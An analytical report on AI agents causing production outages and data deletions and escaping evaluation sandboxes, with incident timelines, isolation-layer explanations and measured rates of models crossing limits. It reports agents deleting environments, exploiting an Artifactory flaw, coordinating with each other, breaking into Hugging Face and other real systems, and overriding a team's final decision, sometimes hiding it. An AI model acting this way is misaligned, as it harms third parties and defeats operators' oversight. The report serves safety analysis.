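Crane had asked for an approval gate, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway instead lets the deletion begin and gives people time to reverse it, the approach that GitLab also preferred after its accident. A delay blocks no legitimate work, and it works even if the platform cannot distinguish an agent's request from a person's.

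The 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed almost immediately, and Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the loss of a little-used archive might go unnoticed for weeks. The delay also applies only when a whole volume is deleted, so it would not protect against an agent that emptied the tables inside a database. Abdelwahab's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is therefore reasonable only if "this issue" means the exact accident at PocketOS.

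### Kiro, December 2025

In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon had launched that July, make changes to a live system, and the system went down. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* made the outage public two months later. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

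Employees also told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. If so, the agent had an engineer's access and was exempt from separation of duties.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. The misconfigured item was a role, a named set of permissions that a user can take on. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to examine their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon called the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and said it had received no customer inquiries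 about it.

The two sides also disagree about a second event. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant, had been involved in an earlier outage. The newspaper quoted Amazon as saying that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So Amazon accepts that the second event happened and denies only that it took place in AWS.

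In its rebuttal about the December outage, Amazon does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to emphasise the AI error or the access-control error. Amazon's strongest point is that a correctly configured role would have stopped the deletion whatever the model produced. The company could fix the role immediately, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will never choose a drastic repair.

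But the role's permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. An engineer with the same permissions might have tried something smaller first. Even if any tool could cause such an accident, some may do so more often than others. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the newspaper's report includes no figures to check this against.

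The role also doesn't explain why the approval gate failed to prevent the deletion. According to Amazon, Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it takes any action, and users configure what it may do. Either somebody had relaxed that setting or somebody approved the deletion, and the public accounts do not establish which. A senior employee said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits the first possibility better. AWS could stop engineers from relaxing the setting on live systems, but that would not help if the gate worked as designed and an engineer mistakenly approved the deletion.

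AWS then introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with staff training. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that this timing fits poorly with the claim of simple user error. That seems unfair, since a company that thinks one engineer had too much access might well require a second to review the work.

The Stack raises more useful questions about who counts as a peer and whether the rule covers access by an agent. Amazon's statement does not specify either point. Reviewing access may also differ from reviewing each change. A colleague could approve an engineer's access in the morning without seeing the command that the engineer's agent runs in the afternoon to delete the environment.

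### Amazon's retail website, March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four incidents of the highest severity in one week. In the worst, shoppers could not check out or see prices and account details for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, citing the Financial Times and CNBC).

An internal document for that week's operations meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, also wrote that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

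Amazon responded that the week's outages were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to systems that let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Amazon's denial covers one week of outages, while the internal document described a trend over several months. "AI-assisted" could also describe a change that an engineer wrote after asking an AI tool for advice, as happened here. Amazon may have deleted the phrase because it was wrong, or to avoid embarrassment.

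In the wiki case, the agent gave advice but made no changes itself. An engineer with legitimate access acted on the advice, so sandboxing the agent or narrowing its credentials would not have prevented the harm. A reviewer might have caught the mistake, but only if they knew more about the system than the wiki contained. A reviewer who consulted the same page or asked the same tool would probably have missed it too.

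Accounts of what Amazon did next also differ. The Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Treadwell's briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

NDTV then reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, citing internal documents that Business Insider obtained. Engineers must document any change to those systems and get two reviews before releasing it.

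Both statements may be true. If the two-review rule applies to every change on those 335 systems, whether or not anyone used AI, then it isn't a requirement specifically for engineers working with AI tools. This is a guess, since Amazon has not explained how the reported rules fit together. Such a design would be sensible, because a pipeline can detect which system a change affects but not whether the engineer took advice from a chatbot, so a rule about AI-assisted changes depends on engineers declaring them.

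A second review also slows releases and risks the larger batches that DORA described. Limiting the rule to 335 systems and 90 days reduces both effects.

### Why incident counts do not give a failure rate

Several organisations collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database groups press reports into numbered incidents. Its entry on Lemkin's database includes The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor and labels its summaries as AI-generated.

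OECD's summaries are not always reliable. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", but the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and Amazon says the role's permissions were too broad. The entry also reports at least two AWS outages, which Amazon disputes. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records significant data loss but does not mention that Railway restored everything.

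Even a perfectly accurate collection could not show how often agents cause accidents, because it has no denominator. Suppose agents do n jobs with access to live systems, each job has a probability h of causing serious damage, and each damaging job has a probability d of becoming public. The expected number of public incidents is then

N = n × h × d

A collection of incidents gives only the number that became public, not the rate at which agents cause damage. If agents had done a million jobs and a tenth of their accidents had become public, ten public incidents would imply one damaging job in 10,000. With 100 million jobs and half of the accidents public, the same ten incidents would imply one in five million. A rising count also doesn't show that agents are getting more dangerous, since companies may just be using them more.

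The probability of disclosure, d, probably varies widely between companies. Lemkin and Crane both posted about their accidents, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. AWS reviewed the Kiro outage internally, and the public heard about it only because employees talked to a newspaper. The Stack notes that only about one AWS incident a year leads to a full public report. Disclosure may also depend on the damage, since a founder has more reason to complain publicly when an agent deletes a customer database than when it deletes a test file.

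Surveys of users are also a poor guide to how often agents do harm. Sutter's *Poll* lists kinds of harm that people at various companies have described, including deleted production data and actions agents took after being explicitly told to take none, and asks readers whether they have seen agents do harm. The answers can show that such accidents happen outside the famous cases. But readers who have seen an accident are more likely to respond, and a report of one accident doesn't show how many jobs the reader has watched agents complete.

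A company could estimate its own h by logging every agent job that has access to production and recording which ones caused damage. It would also need to log the commands its controls blocked, since those never become incidents.

### Which controls were missing

These cases help show how accidents get past particular controls. In all three deletions, the agent's account or token already permitted the command, so no enforced restriction blocked it. A separate production database would have protected Lemkin's data. A narrower token or role would probably have prevented the deletions at PocketOS and AWS. The table's last column covers only the retail outage in which an engineer followed an AI tool's advice.

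| | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro | Amazon retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval gate** | Instruction only; the agent did not comply | Instructions to the agent; no confirmation step in Railway's API | On by default; unclear why it did not prevent the deletion | Not reported |
| **Separation of duties** | None | None for deletions through the API | No second approval, according to employees | Not reported |
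| **Environment isolation** | None; one shared database | Separate staging, but the token also reached production | Not relevant; engineers let Kiro work on a live system | Not relevant; the agent only gave advice |
| **Least privilege** | Agent could write to live data | Token covered the whole account | Role broader than expected, according to Amazon | Would not have helped |
| **Recovery** | Lemkin rolled the database back | Railway restored it from offsite backups | Service returned after 13 hours, according to the Financial Times | Not reported |
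| **Changes afterwards** | Separate databases; approval before publishing structural changes | 48-hour delay on all deletions | Peer review for production access | Two reviews on 335 critical systems, according to Business Insider |

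## Does separating environments keep an agent contained?

PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but its agent found a token that also worked in production, so the separation did not protect the live database. Separating environments takes several layers of protection, each of which limits something different. Reports published in 2026 describe cases where a layer was missing or misconfigured, or where an agent broke through it.

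Most of this evidence comes from tests of hacking ability, in which a developer switches off some of a model's safeguards and asks it to break into practice systems. These tests measure how well a boundary stops an agent that tries to cross it, but not how often an agent would try during ordinary work.

### What each layer limits

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example asks an AI agent to write and test the program that merges duplicate customers. The simplest layer of isolation is to give the agent a separate account that exists only in staging, so production rejects its login. This limits what the agent can do with that account, but not what it can do with any other credential it finds.

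Separate data limits the damage the agent can do with the access it has. If staging contains only invented customer records, the agent can delete or leak them all without hurting anyone. But the tests may miss faults that only real records would reveal, such as those of a father and son at one address. Jobs may also need to be separated from each other, since one agent can leave files in a shared folder that change what the next agent does.

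File-system limits prevent accidental deletions by restricting which folders the agent can alter, and they keep it from finding passwords by restricting which folders it can read. At PocketOS, a read limit could have kept the agent from finding the token.

Outbound network blocking uses a firewall outside the agent's environment to block every connection except those to approved addresses. An agent that has found a production password then can't use it, because it can't reach production. But most software projects need to download packages of ready-made code, so companies usually allow some exceptions. If an approved service can itself reach the internet, the agent might be able to use it to get around the firewall.

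Virtual machines protect the computer on which the agent runs. Companies often run agents in containers, which keep programs apart but share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can give one program control of the whole machine, including the other containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so escaping it also requires a flaw in the simulation. Neither a container nor a virtual machine helps if the agent uses a valid credential over an open network connection, as happened at PocketOS.

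Backups limit how long a loss lasts if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete them. A company can keep them under a different account, or in storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period. Backups don't help with a leak, because restoring a database doesn't remove a copy that somebody else holds.

### How one credential joins two environments

Suppose the retailer gives its agent an account that can access only the staging server and staging database. The test website needs product photos, so the staging server also holds a token for the company's online storage. The retailer keeps its production backups in the same storage, and one of them contains the password for the production database.

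| Credential | Location | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | Given to the agent | Staging server, staging database |
| Storage token | Settings file on the staging server | Product photos, production backups |
| Database password | Inside a backup file | Production database |

According to the access list for its account, the agent can reach two systems. In fact, it can also reach the backups with the token, and then the production database with the password. To find an agent's real reach, start with R₀, the set of systems that its own account opens, and keep adding whatever the credentials stored in those systems open:

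Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {systems opened by credentials stored in Rₙ}

The process ends when a step adds nothing new. The environments are separate only if the final set contains nothing from production. A firewall between staging and the production database would remove the last step in this example, but the agent could still delete the backups.

The retailer could fix this by replacing the token with one that can only read photos, without changing the production database. An engineer could undo the fix just as easily by saving a broad token on the staging server to solve an urgent problem. That would connect the environments again, but the access list for the agent's account would not change.

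### Boundaries that nobody put in place

Sometimes environments are meant to be separate but aren't. Replit's agent could write to live data because development and production shared one database. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, deliberately left out the boundary in a test.

The institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The institute left internet access on, as it normally did in cyber tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

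Leaving the internet connection open makes a test more realistic, since real attackers use the internet too. A company accepts a similar risk when it lets a coding agent look up documentation online. The AI Security Institute reported the incident on 4 August 2026 and no longer allows internet access by default. On 1 October, it published an update on other security changes to its evaluations and the work that remains.

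### Boundaries left open by mistake

Anthropic intended its own cybersecurity tests to be isolated from the internet, and believed that they were. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag challenges in an environment that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had internet access. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not specify which systems were off limits.

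Neither company noticed until OpenAI announced a similar problem on 21 July 2026. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By 24 July, it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, and it made them public on 30 July.

That search missed some transcripts from machines that also had internet access. A fourth incident was found in these transcripts in August, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

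| Model | Runs | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took one company's credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
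| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other three happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations affected by those incidents but reached only two, and neither had noticed anything. The security systems at PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, were among the few controls that reacted at the time. They removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour.

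Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, but many of them may have had no working connection. The figure of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, therefore doesn't measure how often agents misuse an open connection.

Even rare failures matter when a company repeats a test so often. If a boundary fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n runs is

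1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With one failure per 10,000 runs on average, a company that does 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of at least one.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by its models. In September it took a harsher view because it had concluded that the models were biased towards treating real systems as simulated. But it still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. This seems right, because the models used a connection that was already open and did not have to break out of anything.

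METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and staff. As of early December 2026, METR had not published any findings, so most of what is known comes from Anthropic.

METR has been collecting other cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports a total of 44, all involving agents built by major developers. Some agents escaped from test environments, while others fabricated results or did things their users did not want. Like other incident collections, this one does not give a failure rate.

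### Boundaries broken through a flaw

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit weaknesses in software. Their sandboxes could not connect to the internet directly, so they had to install packages through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran internally to download packages for them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet.

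Some of the other protections worked for a while. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox, but the network controls still blocked it from connecting directly to the internet. It got out only through Artifactory, a service OpenAI had approved that could bypass the block.

OpenAI had also intended the agents to work separately, but they did not. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation.

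Artifactory does not keep its users' activity apart, so the agents were never really isolated from each other. The problem was worse because many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one Artifactory login, which agents used in May to leave each other notes. OpenAI removed the login from new jobs in early July, but within days the agents found another way to communicate.

The formula above underestimates the danger of repeated runs when agents can communicate. When runs are independent, an agent that finds a way out does not help the others. At OpenAI, agents shared working passwords and techniques, so one agent's discovery could get hundreds of them past the boundary.

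The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitors its security. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

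OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. They first used Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some unauthorised internet access around then. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and OpenAI discovered that somebody had gained administrator access to it. The company blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

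The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI began stopping the test only after another alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised access through Artifactory. OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes some of the delay to poor internal communication, since the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board. The repair was also too narrow, because OpenAI fixed particular weaknesses in Artifactory but kept relying on it as the barrier to the internet. Another unknown flaw in it was therefore enough to let the agents out again.

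OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read the models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and in June the staff on call had an alert and let the test continue.

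METR's investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not its account of the security failures. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the damage to OpenAI's own systems or the planned repairs. Because they had about 1,300 long transcripts to analyse, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions.

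### What the companies changed

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. If that configuration was wrong, nothing else was there to stop the model.

Anthropic now runs cyber tests without internet access by default, and asks outside organisations to do the same if they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model, and the keys to that service should stay outside the test environment so that the agent can't find them. Testers should also check the configuration before every evaluation.

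A monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during a test, and end the test if the model goes beyond what it is allowed to do. In its own tests, Anthropic uses a monitor that can block an action before it happens, stop the task and alert a person.

Prompts now also have to specify what is off limits. Anthropic recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" over a claim such as "You do not have internet access". This is sensible because the claim becomes false if somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, which may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real. The instruction would still apply, though it relies on the model to follow it.

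Elsewhere in the company, Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access (permissions that stay active even when no one needs them) to model weights or customer data. Its computing clusters also block outbound traffic by default. Most of this work began before the July disclosures, as part of a security effort that started in April. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside partners.

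These measures would probably have prevented the four incidents. Checking the machines beforehand would probably have revealed the open connection, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitor reliably catches the behaviour involved. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests inside its own sandboxes and found several other configuration mistakes that models had used, although none led to harm outside the sandbox. A company running many agents should therefore expect some of its boundaries to be misconfigured at any given time, and have another layer of protection behind them.

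After its agent found an unknown flaw, OpenAI responded by removing Artifactory from its research sandboxes and requiring virtual machines for high-risk work. It also put separate network controls around that work, at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster. It is hard to say how well these measures would work against an agent that finds another unknown flaw.

As with human reviewers, a second control adds little if it shares the first one's weakness, as when two firewalls trust the same package service. OpenAI therefore wants to prevent any supporting service from providing a way around both controls. It is also adding safeguards to stop an agent that takes over one machine from changing the network rules that confine it.

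Stronger isolation makes agents less useful. OpenAI acknowledges that its first restrictions slowed research. A company that cuts a coding agent off from the internet will also block legitimate downloads, unless it supplies approved packages in advance. If the agent's job is to repair a live system, as Kiro's was, the company can't keep it away from production. It can still protect the backups and limit which parts of production the agent can reach.

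Some models also need stronger boundaries than others. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes, but notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

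Breaking into a network and breaking out of a sandbox are different tasks, but both involve finding weaknesses that the defenders missed, so a sandbox that contained GPT-5.6 Sol might not contain GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has drawn a similar conclusion about companies' defences and says that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

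Testers can check a sandbox by letting each new model attack it before the real work begins. Anthropic asks its testing partners to do this without internet access and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. Testers can fix any flaw the model exploits, but a failed escape is weaker evidence about the sandbox's security because the model might have succeeded with more attempts. Anthropic therefore advises partners to test at length before an evaluation that will involve hundreds or thousands of runs.

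## Which restrictions do agents get around, and how often?

Tests of hacking ability leave open how often an agent will go past a limit when nobody has asked it to. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses separately how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed, since harm requires both. For any one restriction,

P(agent gets past it) = P(agent tries) × P(agent succeeds, given that it tries)

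An agent that tries to get around an instruction almost always succeeds, because nothing enforces the instruction. An enforced restriction can block nearly every attempt. Most of the rates below estimate only how often agents try, and most come from Anthropic's tests of its own Claude models.

### Instructions

Instructions affect what agents do, but the effect can wear off quickly. Anthropic measured this by resampling, in which researchers cut off the record of a past run at a chosen point, edit it, and have the model continue from there many times.

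In its September assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic replayed the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the record, 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three.

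Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in two of the other incidents. Real jobs can run to hundreds of turns, so an instruction given at the start may be much less effective by the time it matters. However, these replays began when the model was already close to doing harm, so they may understate how well an instruction works on an agent that has not yet gone wrong.

An instruction's effect also depends on what it covers. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed that run unchanged, the model acted against the company's site 69% of the time, though most of those actions only read data. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut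 it to zero. The model had already identified the company as real but had treated its access as permitted.

Anthropic also built new exercises that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates are high given that the task stated the limit, but another AI model was running the exercises and actively trying to provoke bad behaviour.

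### Claims about the environment

A claim such as "you have no internet access" restrains an agent only by making an action seem impossible. In the four incidents, the claim was false and the models used the internet anyway.

Mythos 5 and an internal research model concluded that the internet they had reached was simulated. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages.

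Evidence that the internet was real did not reliably stop Mythos 5 from publishing the package. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing, with and without added evidence. The evidence raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way.

Telling the agent plainly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. An operator who finds that a claim in the prompt is wrong should therefore tell the agent directly.

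### Limits on one tool

A company may restrict one of an agent's tools but leave another way to get the same result. This was one of the problems that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- getting around limits in a tool for fetching web pages by using an outside service
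- reaching data that required a token or a fee
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server

In most of the cases described in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One of the forms in that report was an invented police tip. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

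Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the summer's incidents and says they had minimal effect. That seems a fair judgement of the damage. But some of them happened while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their own work, so they may be a better guide than a hacking exercise to what an ordinary company should expect. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

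Better models may make this problem worse. In May 2026, engineers at Anthropic wrote that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around "restrictions nobody thought to write down". A limit on one tool is easy to get around because whoever sets it has to think of every other tool that could do the same job.

### Credentials and files within reach

The agent at PocketOS found a powerful token in an unrelated file and used it. Anthropic has since built a test called Siren to measure how often its models do similar things. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*).

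*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes Siren, a honeypot system with 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. Some prompts add pressure, such as urgency, but none instructs or permits the agent to leave the sandbox. All the flawed sandboxes run inside a hardened one, so nothing real is at risk.

Siren separately measures how often a model tries to reach outside, how often it uses what it finds there, and how often that use lacks reasonable justification. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used what they found without reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of unjustified use was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives the same figures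 for Mythos 5 and the newest models.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape in controlled tests. The Siren figures show a large improvement in what models do with a credential they find, but are less reassuring about whether models look for one. If a company's sandbox leaves customer records readable from inside, an agent could expose them just by looking around.

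杨 reports that models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when their instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. The rate fell to about 2% or lower for Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 models. Stating the rules worked better here than the fading reminder would suggest, perhaps because the agents had the rules from the start and were doing routine work.

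### Enforced boundaries

Anthropic also tested whether models would try to cross a simulated sandbox boundary when they could not otherwise finish a task. The tasks involved software engineering, data work and running computer systems, and none was a hacking exercise. The table shows the share of runs with a definite attempt, along with the results of the other two tests.

| Model | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary | Severely harmful action in the out-of-scope exercise | Unjustified use of outside resources in Siren |
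|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% | 25.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% | – |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 models | – | – | 0.6–1.6% |

Anthropic names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its own chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher.

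A model that respects boundaries in one test may still cross them in another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the simulated boundary, but it misused outside resources in an eighth of Siren's scenarios. An outside partner also saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

The boundary-crossing figures count attempts, most of which a sound boundary would stop. However, an agent may try again after being blocked. Anthropic ran a limited number of replays in which a second program blocked the agent's harmful actions. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again, though its variations were fairly simple. An enforced restriction therefore has to withstand repeated attempts, and a burst of blocked actions should prompt someone to check what the agent is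 doing.

### Models from other developers

There is less comparable data on other companies' models. The closest is from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models from six developers in a simulated AI laboratory. In the scenario, the agent had objected to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to say that it withdrew consent. The project lead overruled the objection and said the decision was final. The agent could still alter the experiment's files, so the restriction was only an instruction.

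| Developer | Runs with an unauthorised intervention, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5: 8; Opus 4.6: 13; Opus 4.7: 2; Opus 4.8: 5; Sonnet 4.6: 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 5; GPT-5.5: 7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 19; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4: 8 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6: 11 |

Agents usually told the team what they had done. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hid its intervention in 11 runs, and Kimi K2.6, which did so in one.

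Every model overrode the decision at least twice, so the problem isn't limited to Claude. The samples are too small to rank the models. GPT-5.5 intervened in seven of 20 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by repeatedly testing it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might have intervened more often in a different version. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, but readers can check all 240 transcripts.

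The agents in this scenario were acting on an ethical objection, whereas those in Anthropic's tests were mostly trying to finish a task. Training a model to give up on impossible tasks might do nothing to stop it from overriding a decision it considers wrong.

### Why agents carry on past a limit

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. After the resampling experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless.

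Several of the agents had no permitted way to finish their tasks. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. The internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule.

Anthropic replayed the second case with a new instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the replay started at the point where the model found its target gone, it quit every time within four turns. When the replay started later, as the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. This is good evidence that the lack of an exit contributed to the original behavior, since the exit was what Anthropic changed. It also suggests giving every agent a working way to stop and report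 that it can't do the job, as a simple precaution.

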